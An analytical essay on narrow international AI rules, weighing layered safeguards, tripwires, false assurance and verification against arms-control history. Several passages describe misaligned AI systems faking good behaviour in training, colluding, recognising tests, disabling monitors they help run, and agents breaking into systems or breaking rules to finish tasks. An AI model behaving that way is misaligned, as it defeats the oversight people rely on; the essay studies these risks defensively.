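- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
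- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger system on the combined work.

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions under which a method might fail, and used argument and published results to judge which methods each condition threatens. The table groups human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation together because they fit easily into the way companies already train models. It leaves out three combinations of method and condition that Dung and Mai found unclear.

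| Condition | Cheap methods it threatens | Other methods it threatens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | None | Scientist AI, amplification |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | All three | Debate |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | All three | Representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate |
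| Training on a narrow task makes a model harmful in general | All three | Debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | All three | Debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All three | Debate, representation engineering, amplification |

The three methods that need few resources share five of the seven weaknesses. If a model learns early to pretend to be well behaved, human raters, AI raters and weak supervisors may all reward the pretence. Combining these methods therefore gives much less protection than combining three methods with independent weaknesses would.

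Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition in the table threatens both. Dung and Mai want more research on combining them, but they know of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, and it is uncertain whether debate works in practice.

They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different conditions. Suppose an existing method fails 10 per cent of the time. If a new method fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the old one also fails, there is a 5 per cent chance that both fail. If the new method instead fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the old one, that chance drops to 2 per cent.

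Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two methods that share a condition in their table could fail together, but the table doesn't show how often they would, so it can't be used to estimate β. The table and text are also inconsistent in places. For instance, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they think are promising extra layers because they work so differently from training.

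### The layers beside a treaty rule

Monitoring, testing, security and human response are the safeguards most likely to stand beside a narrow treaty rule.

| Layer | What it could catch | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of computing power | Secret training of new models; a large unexplained use of chips | Activity too small to notice; tampered equipment |
| Testing before deployment | Dangerous abilities and signs of bad behaviour | A system that recognises the test |
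| Security | Attempts to reach forbidden equipment or copy a model elsewhere | An unknown flaw in the software |
| Human response | Anything the other layers report in time | Misleading reports; too little time; too much trust in the system |

The most detailed proposals are for monitoring computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for governments to check how a rival uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying. Each of the six could in principle verify compliance on its own.

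The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but governments could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Monitoring that began today would therefore depend mostly on people, and a government that frightened its AI researchers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programmes and the interviews. Baker and colleagues also point out that verifying a rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. An already-trained system might also plan an attack while using too little computing power for these methods to detect.

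Testing has become less dependable as AI systems have improved. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, AI behaviour that undermines oversight is a major practical challenge for safety tests. Human response also has weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people tend to trust automated systems too much, and that some decisions happen too quickly for a person to review.

One misaligned system could defeat several of these layers if people use it to run them. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to check the oversight. Suppose a company uses the same model to write its security software, grade its safety tests and summarise its monitoring records. If each of the four layers in the table independently fails 10 per cent of the time, all four fail together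 0.01 per cent of the time. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the model is misaligned and can disable the three layers it helps to run, the chance that all four fail rises to about 0.21 per cent. If the people responsible for responding also rely on the model's reports, so that it can disable the fourth layer too, the chance rises to about 2 per cent, 200 times the original figure.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers of defence that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component can't defeat them all. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, but Yang's judges overlapped across companies, and different models might cooperate, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. People may also maintain each layer less carefully because they trust the others.

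A narrow prohibition can be especially useful as one layer of defence if a physical barrier enforces it. Keeping AI systems disconnected from launch equipment protects that equipment even if every test and monitor is wrong about the systems' goals. The barrier shares few weaknesses with the other layers, much as the simple text rules in Yang's test failed in different places from the AI judges. A ban that relies on training a system to refuse shares the weaknesses of that training.

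### A rule as a tripwire

A rule can reduce risk even when it fails to stop the forbidden act. A tripwire, for example, is a rule whose breach is useful as a warning. If well-behaved systems almost never break a clear rule, a system that does break it is probably dangerous.

Suppose companies and governments run 1,000 advanced AI systems. Ten are misaligned, but nobody knows which. In a given year, monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching a misaligned system breaking the rule, and a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a well-behaved one doing so by mistake. On average, the 10 misaligned systems set off two alarms a year and the 990 others set off about one. When an alarm sounds, the probability that the system is misaligned rises from 1 per cent to about 67 per cent. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, it is

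(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67.

The result depends heavily on how seldom well-behaved systems break the rule.

| Chance of catching a well-behaved system in a breach | Probability that a system caught in a breach is misaligned |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 67% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% |

Inspectors can usually agree on whether a system has broken a narrow rule, which gives such a rule an advantage over a broad one. Under a broad rule, such as one against "undue" influence, ordinary business might look like a breach, and frequent false alarms would make each alarm nearly worthless.

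Tripwires would also work poorly on many current agents. Several models in *Unfinished-Bench* often broke a document's rule to finish a user's task, so a breach by one of them would be weak evidence of a hidden aim. A breach by GLM 5.3, which almost always obeyed, would be much stronger evidence. But even a well-behaved system with a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach on each task has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach in 1,000 tasks. The best tripwires therefore forbid acts that a well-behaved system would have almost no reason to attempt.

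Nobody knows the real probabilities for advanced AI. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for revising risk estimates as incidents and test results come in, but they warn that experts struggle to give reliable probabilities. The older nuclear methods also work best when analysts can list the possible failures in advance, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system.

### When no alarm sounds

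A year without an alarm is weak evidence of safety. In the example, it lowers the probability that a system is misaligned from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, because eight of the ten misaligned systems set off no alarm.

A capable system might obey a ban on the final act of an attack until it is ready to succeed, and then the first breach would be the attack. A ban on a preparatory step, such as keeping access to another country's grid controls, is therefore more likely to give warning. But a system that could prepare in some permitted way would have no reason to break this ban, so the ban might give no warning.

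Developers can also weaken a tripwire by responding to it badly. If they retrain a system until the breaches stop, they may correct its aims or merely teach it to avoid detection. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research showing that monitoring can become unreliable when developers use a monitor's scores to train the system. The chance of catching a misaligned system might then fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The company would see fewer alarms and think its systems had become safer.

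An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. If people shut the system down in time after half of the genuine alarms, the tripwire stops one of the ten misaligned systems each year. A company will hesitate to switch off a profitable system when a third of alarms are false, and a government may suspect that a rival's complaint is a pretext. For years, governments did not agree on a response to Iran's breaches, even though inspectors had verified them.

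Governments could reduce the hesitation by deciding on the response beforehand. Several AI companies already have "if-then commitments", which set out what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A treaty could do the same for breaches, for example by requiring a country to suspend a system for 30 days while investigators find out why the breach happened. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 could carry the warning to Beijing, but neither government has publicly promised to switch anything off when a warning arrives.

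## False assurance and when it outweighs the protection

False assurance is confidence in a safeguard that exceeds the protection it gives and so weakens other precautions. After a year without an alarm, or after signing an agreement, the people in charge of a dangerous technology may conclude that it is under control. Their confidence is false assurance only if it is excessive and also weakens other precautions. A minister who overrates a ban on AI launch decisions but keeps funding every other precaution has made a harmless mistake.

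People can become overconfident when one country is secretly breaking the rule, or when every country is keeping it but the danger comes from something it doesn't cover. Better inspections would help expose a secret breach but would do nothing about a gap in the rule, and a run of clean reports might even make people forget about the gap.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it and signed on the first day. The negotiators created no inspection body. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

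Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership hid much of an expanded weapons programme inside a new organisation, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible, and no outsider could go and look. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed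 the Biological Weapons Convention.

The lack of inspections also made people suspect breaches that weren't happening. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme.

The episode is strong evidence that a large breach can stay hidden for decades, but weaker evidence that the treaty made the West careless. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Most countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox because doctors had eradicated the disease, although this left their people more vulnerable to a smallpox weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, and the treaty still has none.

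### What a rival could check about AI

A data centre that trains a medical model can also train a military one, just as a plant that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. Even the victim of a forbidden act may not notice it. OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into several organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and some of those organisations never detected the intrusions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

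In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged how well states could verify different kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
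| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The assessment is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes, for example, that developers could spread the training of a large model across many small data centres, and that militaries will use AI for secret work. The outlook for checking data centres is still fairly good because AI depends on specialised physical chips that inspectors can put controls on. States would have to install purpose-built checking equipment in their data centres. They would also need a data centre that both sides had examined and trusted, where software could check confidential records without exposing them.

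Rules on weapons are harder to verify than rules on data centres, because many weapons move around and because a state that opened its weapons to inspection might reveal how to defeat them. The rules Washington and Beijing have discussed so far are mainly about military decisions, but the two governments could verify a rule about data centres much sooner than one about whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

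### Checking that a human was involved

Bessent's formula, that a human must be "involved" in major military operations, would be difficult for a foreign inspector to check. Mittelsteadt (2021) gives three reasons in *AI Verification*: machine-learned software is often too complex for anyone to read, AI leaves no visible trace when it runs, and governments keep their code secret. Many experts have therefore assumed that an inspector would need access to all of a weapon's software.

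Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only part of a weapon. A military drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting and firing. Its owner could keep most of these secret, and inspectors would assume that AI controls them. The firing subsystem would be a "verification zone", where inspectors could read the code and trace where its commands come from. The drone passes if every command to fire comes from a human operator, and fails if any can come from a secret subsystem, since an AI might be sending it.

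The owner could still change the software after the inspectors leave. To detect this, the inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string that almost certainly changes if the code does. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint radiation electronics give off, which varies with the code being run. Mittelsteadt offers these methods as ideas for engineers to develop, and expects that a determined government could find ways to deceive the inspectors.

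Even if all of this worked, it would show only that a person has to send the command. An officer who approves 200 machine-chosen targets an hour, one every 18 seconds, would pass the inspection. So would a president who orders a launch because of a false warning from an AI system. Inspectors who examine the wiring between a person and a weapon can't tell how much thought the person gave to the decision. A rule that a human must be "involved" is therefore easier to check than one that a human must be in control, but it protects people less.

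Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought it was enough to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". That standard suited missiles, which take years to build and deploy in large numbers. But a government could use a software update to transfer a decision from an officer to an AI system, so an inspection last month might be a poor guide to who makes that decision in a crisis today.

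### When everyone keeps the rule

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments and companies are concentrating on measures that miss the main danger. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower progress, he wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He thinks only a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence would mitigate it. His draft bill for the US Congress would allow other AI development, including for defence, to continue. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published the same month, he urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

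In June he had argued in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that testing models before release and restricting their export "fall far short", because these measures treat AI as a dangerous weapon that people control. He thought a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, and he saw no technical solution in sight for keeping humans in charge of it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, also favours preventing superintelligence outright over expecting the industry "to stop gambling with humanity's future".

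If Miotti is right about what superintelligence could do, the substitution rate for a narrow rule would be close to 1, and the rule would give very little protection against such a system. But it would do harm only if it led people to drop something better. His claim that slowing down would do "nothing" is also stronger than his argument supports. He says capabilities are growing much faster than the research into controlling them, which is only a reason to expect little from extra time.

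Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to the June essay, calls proposals of this kind "unrealistic and ineffectual". It argues that a ban could deprive people of AI that might design vaccines or prevent famine. Yet it also favours a narrow prohibition, in the form of a clear international statement that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the remaining danger is small has less reason to worry about false assurance. If complacency raises the risk by a tenth, it adds one percentage point to a risk of 10 per cent, but only a thousandth of a point to a risk of 0.01 per cent.

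### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord could reassure people too much, much as a narrow prohibition can, though it isn't one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: technical controls within each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The technical controls include making sure that models don't break into computer systems. PYMNTS notes that the accord has no penalties and that companies don't have to publish their audit results. The public might therefore never learn that a company had fallen short.

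Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers would strike both words from an agreement with a company, because nobody could ever show that the company had broken the agreement. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards.

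Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports related points from other critics. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of generative AI, summed up the pledge as "We agree not to be regulated" and "Trust us". Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI regulation, pointed out that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" and said it lets companies define safety on their own terms. Wheeler (2026) also objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define their own oversight.

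The title may also mislead people. The accord doesn't restrict building superintelligence, but anyone who didn't know the administration's new name for AI could easily think it does.

A voluntary commitment can also stay in writing after a company stops doing the work it requires. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous levels of capability. Days earlier, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out the most dangerous level of hacking ability in one model. Anyone who relied on the company's written safety framework without checking who was carrying it out might have been too confident.

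But the reaction to the accord is also evidence that it did not create false assurance. The people who mocked it are unlikely to have relaxed because of it. Amodei signed the accord and still proposed binding legislation two months later, and Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence that November. The accord did not end pressure for stricter rules, though nobody knows whether that pressure would have been greater without it.

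### From reassurance to harm

For a narrow rule to increase danger through complacency, four things have to be true:

1. The people who control other precautions notice the rule.
2. They believe it protects them more than it does.
3. They relax some other precaution as a result.
4. That precaution was reducing the risk.

If any of these is false, the false-assurance factor, *f*, is zero. The people who matter may be voters, legislators who decide a budget, or engineers who decide whether to run another test. A treaty the public doesn't notice could still affect the officials who negotiated it.

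A presidential agreement is easy to notice, and people could plausibly overrate it, especially when the leaders who signed it describe it generously. Trump said of the accord that "we're going to have it be nice and safe", according to Homeland Security Newswire. It is much harder to show that people then relax a precaution that matters, and the evidence on this comes mostly from other fields.

### Seat belts, brakes and helmets

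Risk compensation is when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of it in 1975. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the compulsory safety devices in cars. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast based on earlier trends, and concluded that the devices had not reduced deaths. Some of his data suggested that the devices saved people inside cars but that more pedestrians died, as if drivers had become less careful. No reduction in deaths would mean an *f* of 20 per cent, just enough to cancel the benefit.

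Later research on seat belts has mostly not supported him. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that greater seat-belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. In a 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets, 18 studies did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

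Anti-lock brakes are a better example of compensation. In a Munich trial, taxis with the new brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers who had the new brakes drove more aggressively. Drivers can feel better brakes working, and taxi drivers can earn more by driving faster.

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, reviewed the wider evidence in 2000 and concluded that people sometimes compensate for safety measures by taking more risk. He thought they were likely to compensate only if they noticed the measure, were affected by it, had something to gain from taking more risk, and were free to do so. By these standards, AI companies and governments are more like the taxi drivers than the cyclists. They know about the rules, they are racing rivals, and few laws stop them from cutting back on safety. Evidence from seat belts may therefore underestimate how much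 they would compensate.

### A nudge and a carbon tax

Political complacency may work differently from careless driving. People who think a mild measure has dealt with a problem may stop supporting a stronger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments published in 2019. The stronger measure was usually a carbon tax. The mild one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them, which signed households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out.

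In the first three experiments, some participants could either adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The remaining experiments varied whether people considered the tax or the nudge first. Since nobody had to choose between the two, any fall in support for the tax suggests that the nudge made the tax seem less necessary. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

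| Participants | Support for the carbon tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 201 survey respondents | 70% | 55% |
| 800 respondents: tax described mildly | 72% | 63%* |
| The same survey: tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38%* |
| 802 respondents: green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same survey: pension nudge instead | 44% | 44% |
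| 1,208 respondents, half asked about climate policy | 61% | 43% |
| 641 alumni of a public policy school, half asked about climate policy | 76% | 59% |
| 757 respondents: no extra information | 70% | 60%* |

The falls range from 8 to 19 percentage points. Pooled across the climate experiments, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider fairly small. Expertise gave little protection: more than half of the alumni had held positions with influence over public policy, but as a group they rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, which would cut emissions far more.

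In the last experiment, the researchers told some people how little the nudge would do before asking about the tax. Support for the tax was then 72 per cent, as high as among people who considered the tax first. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. The loss of support therefore seems to come from overestimating the nudge and wanting to avoid the costs of the tax, since support recovered when people were given better information about either one.

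The pension nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people relax only about the problem they think a measure addresses. A ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions may therefore not affect support for rules about AI and pathogens if people see it as a rule about nuclear weapons, but it might reduce that support if they see it as the agreement that made AI safe.

These were hypothetical choices in a survey that measured opinions, not precautions. They can't be converted directly into a value of *f*, because the effect of losing a supporter depends on how close the vote is. In a referendum, a fall from 61 to 43 per cent would defeat the tax, while a similar fall from 76 to 59 per cent would leave it in force.

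### Did arms control lull the public?

Opponents of arms control have long accused it of creating false assurance. Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014) summarises their complaint that treaties lull a nation into "weakness, a false sense of security and unpreparedness". The writer Norman Podhoretz criticised treaties to reduce nuclear weapons in this way when Ronald Reagan was considering them.

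In 1987 Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar at Harvard, examined the record of American arms control agreements and found little evidence that they had lulled the public. He also considered the opposite possibility, that agreements stimulate military effort. In 1963, for example, American military chiefs supported a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere on condition that the government kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improved its ability to detect foreign ones. In 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, made his support for the first agreement limiting strategic missiles conditional on funding for a new submarine and a new bomber.

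American military spending did fall in the early 1970s, but the Vietnam War was winding down, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the missile agreement. Historical cases like these can't give an effect size, because there are few of them and nobody can observe the same country without the treaty. They do show that *f* can be negative. If signing a narrow AI rule led governments to spend more on monitoring and testing, and this lowered the remaining risk by 5 per cent, the rule would be worth more than its direct protection.

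An AI rule may be more likely than an arms treaty to lull people into a false sense of security. In the Cold War, large armed forces and weapons companies had an interest in reminding everyone that the Soviet Union was still dangerous. The companies that know most about the dangers of AI earn their money by building it, so they may have less interest in reminding people of those dangers.

### The break-even point

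With coverage *c* and substitution rate *s*, the fraction of the original risk that remains is

(1 − *c*(1 − *s*))(1 + *f*).

The rule does net harm when this is more than 1. Dividing both sides by the first bracket and subtracting 1 gives the condition

*f* > *c*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *c*(1 − *s*)).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the amount of complacency that exactly cancels the rule's benefit. When *c* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.5, 80 per cent of the original risk remains, so the break-even point is 25 per cent, the increase that would bring the risk back to its original level. The table gives the break-even point for other values.

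| Coverage (*c*) | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 25% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 400% | 67% | 9% |

The easier it is to get around the rule, the less complacency it takes to cancel its benefit. If all the risk moves to other routes, any complacency makes the rule harmful.

The answer therefore depends on which danger people have in mind. In the invented case above, the agreement removed 25 per cent of the total risk if half of the risk on the closed routes came from accidents, but only 6 per cent if most of it came from misaligned systems. Complacency would cancel those reductions if it raised the remaining risk by 33 per cent in the first case or about 6 per cent in the second. Someone who mainly fears an accidental war can therefore support the agreement even if it causes a good deal of complacency, while very little would outweigh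 the benefit for someone who mainly fears a misaligned system.

A hidden breach also lowers the break-even point. Suppose one power secretly breaks the ban on attacking power grids, and the real coverage is 0.2. With *s* still at 0.5, the break-even point falls from 25 to 11 per cent. The breach also makes *f* more dangerous in practice, because people may have dropped the precautions that would have protected them against the forbidden act.

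Nobody has measured *f* for AI, but slightly weaker safeguards could be enough to bring it to 25 per cent. Suppose three independent safeguards cover every route, and each becomes 8 per cent more likely to fail because its budget is a little smaller or its staff a little less alert. A safeguard that failed 10 per cent of the time would then fail 10.8 per cent of the time, which few people would notice. But harm requires all three to fail, so the chance of harm would rise by about 26 per cent (1.08 × 1.08 × 1.08 ≈ 1.26).

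How much people relax probably depends on how much protection they think they have. Suppose they relax enough to raise the remaining risk by 1 per cent for every 4 per cent of the risk they think a rule has removed. If they ignore substitution and think the agreement has removed 40 per cent, *f* is 10 per cent. The agreement then still lowers risk by 12 per cent if the true substitution rate is 0.5, but raises it by nearly 6 per cent if the rate is 0.9. If people in the second case knew that the agreement had removed only 4 per cent, *f* would be 1 per cent, and the agreement would lower risk by 3 per cent. So even a very weak rule can reduce risk a little if people know how weak it is.

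### Keeping complacency low

Governments could state publicly what a rule does not cover. When announcing a ban on AI launch decisions, they might add that it doesn't limit AI in early warning, intelligence or operational planning, and that neither side can yet verify the other's compliance. The carbon-tax experiments suggest that this kind of information works, at least in a survey. An estimate of the rule's effect would be better, though for AI it would be rough.

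A modest name would help for the same reason that the pension nudge did no harm. People are more likely to think the rule covers other AI risks if it is called an "AI safety agreement" than if it is called a "nuclear launch agreement", which names the problem it addresses.

The conditions that American military chiefs attached to the test ban suggest another method. A law approving a narrow AI agreement could also set minimum spending on monitoring, testing and security for the next ten years, so that officials couldn't cut it because the agreement seemed to be working. The chiefs' conditions may have lasted because the chiefs were protecting their own weapons programmes, but safety testing has fewer powerful defenders.

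If a government can't check that its rival is following a rule, it should plan for the possibility that the rival is breaking it. After 1972 this would have meant keeping stocks of vaccine and looking harder for secret laboratories. For an AI agreement it would mean having a person available to question warnings of an attack, and defending power grids as if there were no ban on attacking them. Under the White House Accord, companies could reduce the danger by publishing their audit results, including the failures.

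Leaders who want credit for an agreement may not want to advertise its gaps, but admitting them may lose less support than they expect. In the carbon-tax experiments, 82 per cent of people supported the nudge when they didn't know the size of its effect, and 79 per cent did after learning how small the effect would be, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

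## Whether narrow agreements lead to broader ones or replace them

Even a government that keeps up all its other precautions could end up worse off by signing a narrow agreement if it then loses the chance of a better one. The hopeful view is that a first agreement makes the next one easier, because it builds trust between rivals and gives them offices and inspection routines. A more pessimistic view is that leaders have limited political will for dealing with a rival, and that a shallow agreement uses it up as leaders announce a success and the public stops asking for more.

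The carbon-tax experiments gave some support to the view that narrow agreements replace broader ones, but participants were only asked about hypothetical policies. Governments have been signing narrow treaties for over a century, and some of those treaties later expanded.

### How much a lost treaty would cost

In the invented case used earlier, the broader treaty would leave 20 per cent of the original risk. Let *q*₀ be the chance that governments eventually sign the broader treaty if they don't sign the narrow one, and *q*₁ the chance if they do. Without the narrow agreement, the expected risk is 100 − 80*q*₀ per cent of the original. With the narrow agreement and a substitution rate of 0.5, it is 80 − 60*q*₁ per cent.

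Signing the narrow agreement therefore lowers the expected risk if *q*₁ is more than (4*q*₀ − 1)/3. The table gives this break-even value of *q*₁ for several substitution rates. Where the break-even value is 0%, the narrow agreement is worth signing even if it rules out the broader one.

| Substitution rate (*s*) | *q*₀ = 10% | *q*₀ = 40% | *q*₀ = 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
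| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 37% | 68% |

A rule that gives real protection can afford to damage the prospects of a broader treaty. A rule that is easy to get around can't, because it has so little to offer in exchange. (The calculation ignores timing, which favours the narrow agreement if the broader one would take years to negotiate.)

### Easy music

States keep most of the treaties they sign, generally without any threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded from this that future treaties could also work without enforcement. In reply, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states generally comply, but doubt that this shows much.

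They object that states choose which treaties to sign, so a perfect record of compliance may only mean that a treaty required very little. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras play as accurately as before, although the board has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

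Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because states gain little by breaking it.

In one example, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. The threat that a cheated country will raise its own tariff again for a while deters cheating. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, the threatened retaliation must last two periods. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions.

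In the 1990s, governments agreed to more demanding trade rules and strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the previous system, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, created along with the new rules, approves retaliation automatically unless the offender complies or pays compensation.

If this is right, ten years of perfect compliance with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons would provide almost no evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would keep an agreement to stop training larger models. Neither president wanted to hand launch decisions to a machine anyway, but both governments want larger models.

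### How interests change

A shallow agreement may still change what governments want next. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaty-making as a process in which states discover and sometimes redefine their interests. Before the talks that led to the first ozone treaty, for example, the US State Department had to clear its position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environment and space agencies, and several other offices. This required people who had never thought about the ozone layer to form a view on it.

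Once a treaty is in force, some officials have the job of following it, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade them. Chayes and Chayes also point out that some agreements contain few obligations because governments intend them to build consensus for more specific rules later.

Chayes and Chayes wrote three years before Downs and colleagues, who were partly answering them, but their argument suggests a reply. A record of compliance at one moment may prove little, as Downs and colleagues argue, but the offices and habits behind it may make a deeper treaty possible ten years later.

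Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They also note that full compliance with the international whaling convention's quotas did not stop whale numbers from crashing, because the quotas were too high.

To choose between the hopeful and gloomy views, it helps to look at what happened after governments signed narrow treaties.

| Treaty | What it limited | Where effort moved | What followed |
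| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers | Cruisers | Limits on cruisers in 1930; Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968; a full test ban in 1996 that has never entered into force |
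| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | More warheads on each missile | Looser limits than planned cuts in 1979; real cuts in 1991 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eight chemicals that destroy ozone | Replacement chemicals, some of them powerful greenhouse gases | A near-total phase-out, and limits on the replacements |

### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington treaty was narrow, but it strictly limited the ships it covered. Britain and the United States each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, and mostly stopped building new capital ships for ten years.

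The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set no total for cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, because the countries negotiating it could not agree on one. It limited only the individual ships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Navies responded by building cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit their numbers. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed on 18 of these heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, along with limits on destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits.

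Governments closed the route that the first treaty had left open, but it took them eight years. The treaty also shifted effort toward aircraft carriers, which proved more dangerous than battleships in the Second World War. It let countries convert some of their unfinished capital ships into carriers, and the United States and Japan converted two each.

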